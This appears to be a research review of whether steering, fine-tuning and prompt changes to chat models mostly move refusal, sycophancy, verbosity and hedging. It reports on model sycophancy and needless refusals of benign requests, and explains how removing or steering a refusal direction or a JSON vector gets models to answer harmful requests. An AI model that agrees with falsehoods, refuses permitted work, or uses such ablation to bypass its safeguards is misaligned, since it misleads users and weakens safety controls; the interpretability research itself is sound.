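# Whether changes to a chat model mostly move the same few assistant behaviors

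## The claim, the terms and what would test it

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to answer as an assistant. People later adjust such models by rewording the instructions, training on new examples, or altering the model's internal activity while it writes. They usually mean to change one trait, but another often shifts too. The reported side effects repeatedly involve the same few behaviors: how readily the model refuses, how readily it agrees with the user, how much it elaborates and how much it hedges. This pattern suggests the hypothesis that assistant training leaves a few dominant behavioral directions inside the model, and that almost any later change moves those before anything else.

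In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, answer more often in JSON, a text format that other software can read. They computed a vector from ordinary requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, then added it to the model's internal activity without changing the model's weights. The share of valid JSON answers on test prompts rose from 61 to 74 percent. The number of harmful answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, also rose, from zero to 46 (11.5 percent).

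One such case fits the hypothesis, but it also fits many others. Refusal may be unusually easy to disturb, or the edit may have disturbed fifty behaviors and the experimenters scored only one. Telling these explanations apart requires a more systematic method.

### From post-training to a steering vector

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the assistant's default character, lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning with rewards from a second model that was itself trained on human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Under the hypothesis, post-training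 is the cause, so a complete test also looks at the base model. If the base model already shows the same imbalance, post-training did not cause it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes base models in its study of truthfulness and refusal.

A chat model keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers computes something from the vector and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. A direction is a vector in this space along which some behavior rises or falls. For example, shifting the residual stream along a direction for answer length makes answers longer or shorter, depending on which way it is shifted. A behavior need not have a single direction of its own. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis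 of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) represents each behavior by a plane, which takes two directions to define.

The common recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, who steered dozens of behaviors one at a time and scored 67, used about 50 pairs of prompts for each. One prompt in a pair calls for the behavior and its twin suppresses it. The researchers run both through the model, record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and subtract the averages:

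v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the recordings with the behavior and h⁻ for those without. Shrink the residual stream to two numbers and the arithmetic is easy to follow. If the wordy prompts average (3, 4) and the terse ones (1, 4), then v is (2, 0): whatever the two sets share cancels, and the difference remains. Activation steering adds that difference back while the model generates text:

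h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With α at 0.5, a residual stream of (1.5, 3.8) becomes (2.5, 3.8). In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) add αv at one chosen layer for every token the model generates. Ong and colleagues first scale v to length one and then multiply it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so an α of 0.02 adds a vector 2 percent as long as the typical residual stream. Steering can also remove a direction by subtracting from h the part that lies along v.

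Any systematic difference between the two sets of prompts ends up in v, wanted or not, and this weakness in the recipe affects everything later. In the JSON experiment, the paired requests differed in format, but one request in each pair also had an extra explicit instruction, so the vector may encode some general instruction-following as well as JSON formatting. A side effect that comes from the prompt pairs is a property of the vector and isn't evidence about post-training.

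### Four kinds of perturbation

Steering is one of four kinds of perturbation relevant to the hypothesis. It changes the residual stream during generation, and the model is unchanged once steering is switched off.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples and permanently changes its weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that people generally expect narrow training to change behavior on the narrow task and little else. It then discusses the best-known exception, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples develops broad bad behavior.

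A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse.

An ordinary prompt change can be a single sentence. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked models to show one trait at a time, such as being concise, friendly or expert, and scored them on the others. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make it less verbose. Combined with other prompt changes, the line hurt code quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

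Each kind of change needs its own comparison. For steering, the comparison is a random vector of the same strength, since any strong enough vector will change behavior somehow. For prompts, it is the same request without the adjective. For fine-tuning, it is a matched control, a second model trained on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones. Without this control, nobody can separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of further training of any sort.

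The count also has to exclude intended effects. A jailbreak is meant to lower refusal, so a drop in refusal doesn't show that changes aimed at other behaviors easily move it. A jailbreak is useful here for its effects on behaviors other than refusal. Besides the JSON vector, Xiong and colleagues tested one built to make the model more compliant. That vector was aimed at refusal of harmless requests, so its effect on refusal was also intended. Of the two, only the JSON vector produces a cross-effect in the strict sense, which is a change in one behavior caused by steering or training a different one.

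### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and any of them could hold without the rest:

1. A few shared patterns account for most of the changes.
2. The same behaviors move whatever the perturbation.
3. Those behaviors move first, at the smallest dose.
4. They are refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user at the cost of accuracy), verbosity and hedging.

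To test whether a few patterns account for most of the changes in behavior, researchers need a table with a row for each perturbation, a column for each behavior, and the change in that behavior in each cell. The claim holds if a few patterns can reproduce most of the table and a scrambled version would need many more, but not if both would need about the same number.

Whether the same behaviors move each time is a separate question from whether a few patterns cover all the changes. Suppose steering only makes answers longer or shorter, while fine-tuning only makes them more cautious or more blunt. Two patterns then cover everything, but no behavior moves under both methods. Or suppose the same thirty behaviors out of sixty shift every time, in unrelated combinations. The list of behaviors that move is then stable, but no small set of patterns covers the changes. The test is to rank behaviors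 by how far they move under steering, under prompts and under fine-tuning, ideally on the same model, and see whether the rankings agree. Rankings that agree no better than chance would refute the claim.

Testing which behaviors move first requires measuring how strong a change must be to move each one. For steering, that strength is the coefficient α. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of the threshold as the smallest α on a fixed grid from 0.25 to 20 that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. If no α on the grid does so, the threshold is recorded only as above 20. The paper compares many vectors on one behavior, whereas testing the hypothesis requires applying one vector and recording which of many behaviors crosses its threshold at the lowest α. On a strong reading, refusal and its companions should cross before every other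 behavior, including the trait the vector is meant to change. On a weaker reading, they need only cross before the other behaviors it is not meant to change. If formality or humor regularly crossed before them, the claim would be wrong on both readings.

Hardly any experiment has this design. Most report the effect at a single strength, or a slope fitted across a range, and neither establishes the order. Dose curves are not always straight. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes some that rise smoothly and then drop sharply, one that gets worse before it jumps to a new kind of behavior, and some that only decline. A high dose can also hide differences. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors that look nearly identical at full strength differ at moderate strength. The number of examples or training steps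 is a rough measure of dose for fine-tuning, but it is hard to say what the dose of a reworded prompt would be.

The last claim names four specific behaviors, and it is the easiest to confirm by accident because a study that scores only refusal cannot detect changes in anything else. A fair test scores a long list of behaviors, fixed in advance, on prompts where each behavior could plausibly appear. A request for a poem about cats, for example, gives a model no reason to refuse. If other behaviors change most, the test refutes the claim. Existing lists don't match the four behaviors well. Ong and colleagues list 67 behaviors, including refusal strictness, thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure, but none is labeled sycophancy. The closest is pushing back on a false premise in the user's question. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviors, including sycophancy but not verbosity or hedging.

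### Counting the patterns

A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits any table into patterns. Each pattern is a fixed profile across the behaviors, say "longer, more examples, fewer one-line answers", which every perturbation shows to a greater or lesser degree or in reverse. The decomposition also gives each pattern a size σ, and σ² measures how much of the table's variation the pattern carries. The effective dimension condenses these sizes into one number, the participation ratio:

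effective dimension = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

If four patterns carry 64, 16, 10 and 10 percent of the variation, the top of the fraction is 100², or 10,000, and the bottom is 64² + 16² + 10² + 10², or 4,552. The ratio is about 2.2, so the four patterns count as little more than two equal ones. Four equal patterns would give exactly 4, and a single pattern exactly 1. The ratio doesn't show which behaviors make up the patterns, so two models can both score 2.2 with no patterns in common.

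Differences in scale can also easily make the number misleadingly low. If ten behaviors move independently, but one has a variance of 100 and the other nine a variance of 1, the formula gives about 1.2 because the high-variance behavior dominates the calculation. Ong and colleagues therefore put every behavior on the same scale before they count.

The effective dimension means little without a baseline, and the number of columns is the wrong one. Random noise in a table of P rows (perturbations) and Q columns (behaviors) has an effective dimension of roughly PQ/(P + Q). With 50 rows and 50 columns that is 25, so a result of 20 would be nearly what noise alone produces. With five perturbations and 50 behaviors it is about 4.5, so a result of four or five would not show that behaviors move together. A better baseline is the effective dimension of the same table after its entries are shuffled.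 Shuffling keeps every number but destroys the arrangement, so any gap between the real and shuffled results has to come from behaviors that move together. A stricter version shuffles only within columns, which also preserves how sensitive each behavior is to the perturbations.

Shuffling does not control for any near-synonyms in the list, such as thoroughness and depth of explanation. Their columns will rise and fall together even without perturbations, and a shuffle breaks that link along with all the others. Running the same count on the scores for ordinary, unperturbed answers would check for this problem. If those scores are equally simple, the simplicity comes from the list.

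### Judges and headroom

Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many to rate by hand, so nearly all of this work relies on judge models, which are language models that score another model's responses against a written rubric. Ong and colleagues' rubric contains a one-sentence definition of the behavior, the user's request, the response, and four rating levels, each with a worked example. They average the ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so 70 percent on a 2 and 30 percent on a 3 gives a score of 2.3.

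One kind of judging error would look like evidence for the hypothesis. If a judge rates longer answers as more thorough, helpful and expert, a change in length alone will shift many scores at once and look like a dominant pattern. A second judge from another model family helps with quirks of the first, and Domingues and colleagues use two, computing the change separately under each before averaging. But two judges may share a bias, and models agree with each other much more readily than with people. Adarsh and colleagues had a person score 120 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and kept 15 of 26 measures, dropping those on which the person and the judge agreed too weakly about the direction of change. Ong and colleagues found that their two judges ranked answers almost identically, but a human rater matched the main judge to the preset standard on only four of 15 behaviors.

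The other trouble is headroom, how far a rate can still move before it hits its limit. A behavior that appears in 95 percent of answers can rise by 5 points at most. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each change by the room above the starting rate:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. A ten-point rise from 50 to 60 percent gives 0.2, while one from 5 to 15 percent gives about 0.11. The formula suits bad behaviors that mostly increase, but it is awkward for decreases. A drop from 95 to 85 percent gives −2, even though the maximum is 1.

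Headroom matters for this hypothesis because post-training pushes refusal of plainly harmful requests close to 100 percent. The rate then has almost no room to rise, so even random changes to the model would tend to lower it. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers at the start of the JSON experiment, so its score could only stay the same or get worse.

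## Whether each behavior has its own internal direction

If post-training leaves dominant directions for refusal, sycophancy, elaboration and hedging, researchers should be able to find them. They have found one for refusal of harmful requests. The evidence on sycophancy is mixed, the evidence on hedging comes mostly from one study of short factual answers, and there is very little evidence on elaboration.

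A difference of means yields a vector for any two sets of prompts, so a vector should pass two further tests before it counts as a behavior's direction. The position of the residual stream along the vector should predict what the model is about to do, and adding or removing the vector should control the behavior. Some vectors pass only one of these tests, and a vector that passes both may still account for only part of what the behavior's name covers.

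### Refusal

Later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference of means at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else. This direction was both necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it. When they removed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

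Removing the refusal direction had little effect on other test scores. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and math moved by at most 1.5 points, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This suggests that refusal is fairly easy to isolate. But the selection rule favored vectors with few side effects, and these tests don't measure sycophancy or hedging.

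The two sets of prompts also differed in harmfulness, so the direction found by difference of means may reflect harmfulness as well as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this with benign prompts that a model wrongly refuses. The direction that separates them from benign prompts the model answers has a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Much of what people call the refusal direction may therefore be a harmfulness direction that leads to refusal.

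The same study computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request that models decline, including hate speech, professional advice they are not qualified to give, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. Typical similarities between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. Two directions for the same kind of request, computed from different prompts, usually had a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. The researchers then steered Gemma-2-9B along each of the 11 and counted refusals of benign prompts:

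| Steering strength | Lowest refusal rate among the 11 directions | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 29% |
| 30 | 38% | 82% |
| 60 | 47% | 100% |
| 100 | 88% | 100% |

At strength 100 the model refuses almost everything, whichever direction is used. At strength 30 the directions differ a lot. The direction for unqualified advice made the model refuse 82 percent of benign prompts, while the directions for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as a person each led to refusal of 38 to 40 percent. All 11 vectors have the same length, so length doesn't explain the gap. According to the study, every refusal direction works as the same control knob, but this holds best at the highest strength. The lower strengths matter more for a hypothesis about which behaviors move at the smallest dose.

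The directions also affect how the model refuses. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about the limits of a computer program in all 25 test cases, while the direction for help with crimes produced mostly safety refusals. This link is weaker in other models. In Llama-3-8B, the person-related direction most often led to safety refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar split in Gemma-2-9B between safety refusals and refusals of the "I'm a large language model" sort. Boosting the internal features for the safety style made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions in that style, and boosting those for the other style made it refuse 7 in that style. One steered answer called learning a language potentially dangerous. Removing the features weakened safety refusals, but the effect on the other style was too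 small to distinguish from zero.

Still, the different kinds of refusal have something in common. Part of the evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the residual stream into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the 11 kinds of request, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At the middle layer of the three they examined, any two kinds shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, compared with about 61 expected by chance. Ten of the 11 rankings used the same benign prompts, which inflates the overlap to an unknown degree. The kinds of refusal also differ in part, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests they decline for reasons other than safety.

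*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched the residual stream for regions in which every vector controls refusal. It found such regions, called cones, with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions a person has to use at once to control refusal. They call a behavior t-dimensional if control improves with each direction up to the t-th and then levels off, both for adding directions and for removing them. They tried one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and found that one was enough for refusals of harmful requests.

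The five-dimensional and one-dimensional results are compatible because steering needs only one well-chosen vector, even when many different vectors in a five-dimensional cone would work.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they told the models to refuse every request. Even five directions did not reliably control this instructed refusal. Removing them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the answers less coherent. The directions that controlled safety refusal also had little effect on instructed refusal. The comparison is flawed, though, because the method of finding the directions changed along with the behavior. The safety directions came from harmful and harmless prompts, and the instructed-refusal directions came from finished refusals and finished answers to the same question. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) shows that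 in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, refusal depends on the written reasoning as well as on the residual stream.

Refusal of harmful requests thus comes close to what the hypothesis needs, which is one direction that researchers can both read and use for control. But "refusal" also includes needless refusals of benign requests, and an experiment that counts those may be tracking a different direction from one that counts refusals of harmful requests.

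### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with false claims and praising the user, with genuine agreement. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. If a model that can give the right answer says 5 instead, it shows sycophantic agreement, and if it adds that the user is brilliant, it also shows sycophantic praise. Agreeing with a user who believes the answer is 6 is genuine agreement.

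In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity falls to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stays nearly at right angles to both throughout. The model seems to start with a general signal for agreement, then separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones in later layers.

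The steering results only weakly support the separation, because a single agreement axis could also produce them. Averaged over layers, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, and the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0. But before steering, the model already accepted every correct claim and almost no false ones. A vector that simply made it agree more would have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at its ceiling. The test of genuine agreement steered downward, when sycophantic agreement was already near zero and had almost no room to fall.

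Better evidence comes from a harder test that used TruthfulQA questions. Before steering, the model endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of answers, so steering could raise or lower sycophantic agreement. The intended effect was 4.5 times the side effect for the sycophantic agreement direction and 2.9 times for the genuine agreement direction. Praise also looks separate. Sycophantic agreement started near zero, so steering toward praise could easily have raised it, but in Qwen it barely did. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a 38.8-point rise in praise came with a side effect of 7.9 points.

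Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, split sycophancy into three modes by motive, which were agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. They wrote a system prompt for each mode and ran a Gemma-2 model on 948 social situations under each prompt and under a neutral one. They then subtracted the neutral activations to isolate what each mode added. From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier could identify the mode perfectly from the residual stream, although the modes were hard to tell apart in the finished text. The classifier may have recognized the system prompt rather than the mode, but accuracy was still 96.7 percent when the situation alone supplied the pressure.

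The three modes of sycophancy (approval-seeking, warmth and conflict avoidance) share one dominant direction and differ only in directions that carry less of the variation. This is the sycophancy finding that best fits the hypothesis, although all three vectors subtract the same neutral recording, which by itself gives them something in common. When the researchers added a mode's eight main directions to a neutral run, they recovered 98 percent of the behavioral shift for approval-seeking, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run disrupted it by less than 7 percent. The directions are therefore enough to induce sycophancy, at least in two of the modes, but the model can be sycophantic without them. In contrast, Arditi and colleagues could induce refusal by adding their refusal direction and suppress it by removing that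 direction.

Giving in under pressure is the most troublesome case. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then objected to the answers in one of four scripted ways, such as asking whether the model was sure. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases, respectively. For each question, the researchers took the residual stream just before the second answer and compared cases where the model switched with cases where it kept its first answer.

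The researchers scored the resulting direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip lies further along it than a randomly chosen hold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. Qwen's residual stream has 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every case, so a direction can appear to separate almost any division of the cases. With all the data, the best scores on left-out questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Both were below 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction, and close to the chance thresholds from shuffled labels, 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. The same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so it does find a direction when there is a clear one.

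The failure comes from tests on two very small models, using one position in the text and one way of computing directions. A larger model might have a better direction, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives some evidence on this. In Qwen3-4B, steering with a vector computed from held and abandoned answers can make the model cave less, but it also makes the model less willing to correct wrong answers. The vector appears to control willingness to change an answer, whether or not the change is an improvement. In Qwen3-8B the vector was weak, lowering the rate of caving from 4.8 to 3.2 percent at best, and in OLMo-2 7B it did no better than a random one.

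Researchers can steer sycophancy with a single vector despite this fragmentation. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that this works because a difference of means computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each component, so the vector moves several components together. Sycophancy scores can also mix these components. When a study reports that sycophancy rose after some perturbation, the score may reflect more praise, more agreement with false claims or less resistance to pressure, and these changes need not occur together.

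### Elaboration and hedging

There is little evidence on whether elaboration, meaning how much a response adds beyond the literal request, has its own direction. The closest research is about the length of worked reasoning, mostly on math problems. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a linear formula can predict from a model's residual stream how many tokens it has left to write. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction given by this formula at layer 24 changed the average length of its answers to grade-school math problems from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. At two earlier layers, most settings damaged the text or failed to change its length as intended. The experiment did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

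*Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a more familiar method, a difference of means between verbose and terse versions of the same prompts, and applies it to the length of written reasoning. Steering toward verbosity can make more answers fail outright, and the failed answers can be unusually long, so counting them would overstate how well the vector controls length. *S3-CoT* (2026) also looks for a length direction, in both ordinary chat models and models trained to reason at length, and again tests it mainly on grade-school math.

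These results make it plausible that a model has a direction for length, but a longer answer doesn't always contain elaboration, meaning material the user didn't ask for. A paragraph of history added to the name of Mongolia's capital is elaboration, while a longer worked solution to an arithmetic problem may add nothing beyond the request. The math experiments also don't settle whether added examples, background, warnings and offers of further help increase and decrease together. If each has its own direction, "elaboration", like "sycophancy", may be one name for several separate behaviors.

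*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the one substantial study of hedging. It defines verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to a claim after hearing the answer, so "Bournemouth" scores lower than "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The researchers had a judge model rate many answers on this scale, then took the difference in mean activations between the questions with the most and the least hedged answers. They did this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

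Adding the vector made all three models' answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A vector derived from one set of questions had the same effect on the other two sets. Qwen2.5-7B responded much less than Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers attributed this to the greater overall length of its residual stream, which means that adding a vector of fixed length changes it proportionally less.

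The vector controls how doubtful an answer sounds, which is only loosely related to how uncertain the model is. To estimate the model's uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this measure and the doubt expressed in the answers ranged from 0.59 on one set of questions to 0.05 on another. To make the expressed doubt match the uncertainty, they added more of the vector where the model was uncertain but did not sound it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of confidently stated wrong answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 percent on average. Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the vector's direction. On one set of questions, the rate fell from 23.3 to 19.0 percent with the real vector and to 20.1 percent with a random one, though the real vector did much better on the other two sets.

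The intervention also made models decline to answer more often. The average rate rose from 19.1 to 27.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.8 to 21.2 percent in Mistral-7B. This isn't surprising, since "I don't know" expresses the same kind of uncertainty as "maybe", only more strongly. But the direction may have as much to do with declining to answer as with qualifying an answer. The study also covers only answers of about a sentence. Much of the hedging in chat consists of caveats and disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, and it isn't known whether these lie along the same direction.

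Hedging comes close to refusal when a model declines to answer because it lacks knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, another asks for something the model should not provide, and the other two are acceptable versions of these. In six models, the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

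Two of the four behaviors in the hypothesis, refusal and hedging, may partly share a direction. If a perturbation raises both, that may be one effect counted twice. However, the overlap concerns outright refusals to answer, and including "probably" in an answer is much milder.

### From control to side effects

Refusal has an internal direction that controls it, and sycophancy and hedging have directions that control parts of them. The existence of these directions doesn't imply that other perturbations will push on them too.

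Internal directions are common. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work on directions for truth, humor, sentiment and language. If a controlling direction were enough to make a behavior easy to disturb, humor should be as easy to disturb as refusal, which would contradict the hypothesis that refusal is special.

A direction can also be good for steering without being what the model normally uses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several increasingly strict senses in which a model might represent something as a direction, and notes that steering often works when the representation only partly meets them. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested the refusal and sycophancy directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For refusal, they disabled internal connections that feed the direction, which removed the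 model's tendency to refuse. Restoring only the value along that direction recovered 94.2 percent of the loss. For sycophancy, steering along the direction cut the judged score from 80.2 to 38.7. But when they took a run with an instruction to be sycophantic and replaced only the value along that direction with the value from a run with the opposite instruction, they reproduced less than a third of the change in behavior that the instructions cause. Most of that change goes through other parts of the residual stream. A reworded prompt or a round of fine-tuning could therefore make a model more sycophantic with little movement along the direction that steers it best.

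Even when the model uses the identified direction to produce a behavior, as it seems to for refusal of harmful requests, another perturbation can affect the behavior through that direction only if it shifts the residual stream along it. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. A humor vector unrelated to refusal would therefore shift the residual stream along the refusal direction by less than 2 percent of the vector's length. Real steering vectors aren't random and may overlap much more, or later layers may convert a shift along one direction into a shift along another. Experiments that steer only refusal can't establish whether either happens with the humor vector.

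A behavior can also be easy to disturb without having a good direction of its own. In the Qwen3-8B experiment in *Room to Reconsider*, the vector built to control caving did so only weakly, but random vectors of the same strength changed how often the model caved. They also changed how often it corrected its mistakes, and the two changes stayed in a fixed ratio of about 0.6.

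## The experiment that steered one behavior and scored 67

Ong and colleagues built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviors, steered three open chat models with one vector at a time, and scored every answer on all 67 behaviors. The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behavior often changed others, and these side effects followed about five shared patterns. The largest is elaboration, which is strongly tied to refusal in Qwen but only weakly in the smaller Gemma.

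### From one prompt to one entry in the table

The 67 behaviors cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include using analogies, writing unit tests and declining borderline requests. Ong and colleagues fixed the list in advance and didn't drop any behaviors to suit the results.

One entry in their table records how steering toward minimal answers changes the use of examples. (A minimal answer contains only what the user directly asked for.) In Gemma-3-4B, the entry takes five steps to produce:

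1. The prompt pairs for minimal answers give a difference-of-means vector at layer 16.
2. The model answers 96 prompts with the vector added at five strengths, four times at each strength.
3. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rates each answer's use of concrete examples on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, the researchers fit a straight line to the ratings as α increases. The average slope over the prompts is the entry.
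5. To turn the slope into rating points, they multiply it by the width of the range of α.

The result is −0.92. If α runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the width is 0.04 and the slope is −23. Steering from one end of the range to the other therefore lowers the answers' score for examples by almost a full point, one of the largest side effects in this model. The same answers supply the other 66 entries in the row. The whole table takes about 128,000 answers per model and more than eight million ratings.

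The researchers wrote the 96 prompts, in six sets of 16, to give the behaviors a chance to appear without naming them. One set contains harmless requests that look risky, which the model might refuse. Before building the table, the researchers tested each set and rejected it if a vector's effect on its own behavior was less than 1.5 times its largest side effect. This rule makes widespread side effects harder to find, so the positive result is more credible.

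The steering strength, α, differed a great deal between models. Ong and colleagues raised α for each vector until the text began to lose coherence, then stayed below that point. The limits ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.02 to 0.1 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen. α is a fraction of the residual stream's typical length, so the push in Qwen was often ten or more times larger in proportion. This may explain some of the differences between Qwen and the Gemmas.

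A vector counted as working if it moved its target behavior in the intended direction on at least one prompt set and did not move it significantly in the wrong direction on any. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors met this standard.

### How many patterns there are

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
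| Median size of those side effects, in rating points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of variation in the largest pattern, raw table | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Effective dimension, standardized table | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Effective dimension after shuffling, standardized table | 23–26 | 23–26 | 23–26 |

A typical vector significantly changed about 22 of the other 66 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B and 32 or 33 in the other two models. Most of these changes were small. Only 7 percent exceeded half a point in Gemma-3-4B, and 22 to 23 percent did in the other two.

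The effective dimension strongly supports the claim that a few patterns account for most changes, at least for steering. The behaviors move as if they had about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 for the shuffled tables. Shuffling only within columns gives about the same baseline.

The 64 percent comes from the raw table and the effective dimension of about five from the standardized one, so the two figures shouldn't be combined. If one pattern accounts for 64 percent of the variation, the effective dimension can be at most 1/0.64², or about 2.4, and the raw effective dimension is 2.3. With an effective dimension of 4.6, no pattern can account for more than about 47 percent. Differences in scale explain much of the raw table's apparent simplicity, because a shuffle that keeps each behavior's scale still gives a raw effective dimension of only about 11. The standardized figure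 is the better count of patterns, while the 64 percent measures the largest pattern's share of the total movement.

That share also depends on the list of behaviors. More than a dozen of the 67 involve adding something, such as examples, analogies, citations, practice exercises, documentation, unit tests or suggested next steps. If the list included a dozen kinds of refusal, refusal would be more likely to rank first.

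### Which behaviors move

The size of a side effect depends much more on which behavior is affected than on which vector is used. In Gemma-3-4B, the affected behavior explains 45 percent of the variance in effect size, and the vector explains 8 percent. The figures are 34 and 15 percent in Gemma-3-12B, and 49 and 5 percent in Qwen. Some behaviors are therefore easy to move with many different vectors, as the hypothesis predicts.

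In Gemma-3-4B, six of the nine largest side effects involve two behaviors, giving examples and initiative (volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for). The other three involve building up background knowledge for a learner, writing simply for beginners, and writing punchy advertising copy. The largest side effect is a 1.09-point rise in initiative from steering the model toward explaining its policies clearly. Steering toward more secure code raises initiative by 0.92 points. None of the nine involves refusal or expressing uncertainty.

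These behaviors also define the largest pattern, in which initiative, examples and teaching background rise together while punchy copy and minimal answers fall. This contrast between elaborate and terse answers appears in all three models, but the vectors with the most side effects differ from model to model. The smaller patterns aren't stable enough to name, so there is no basis for assuming that the other four or so are behaviors such as refusal, sycophancy and hedging.

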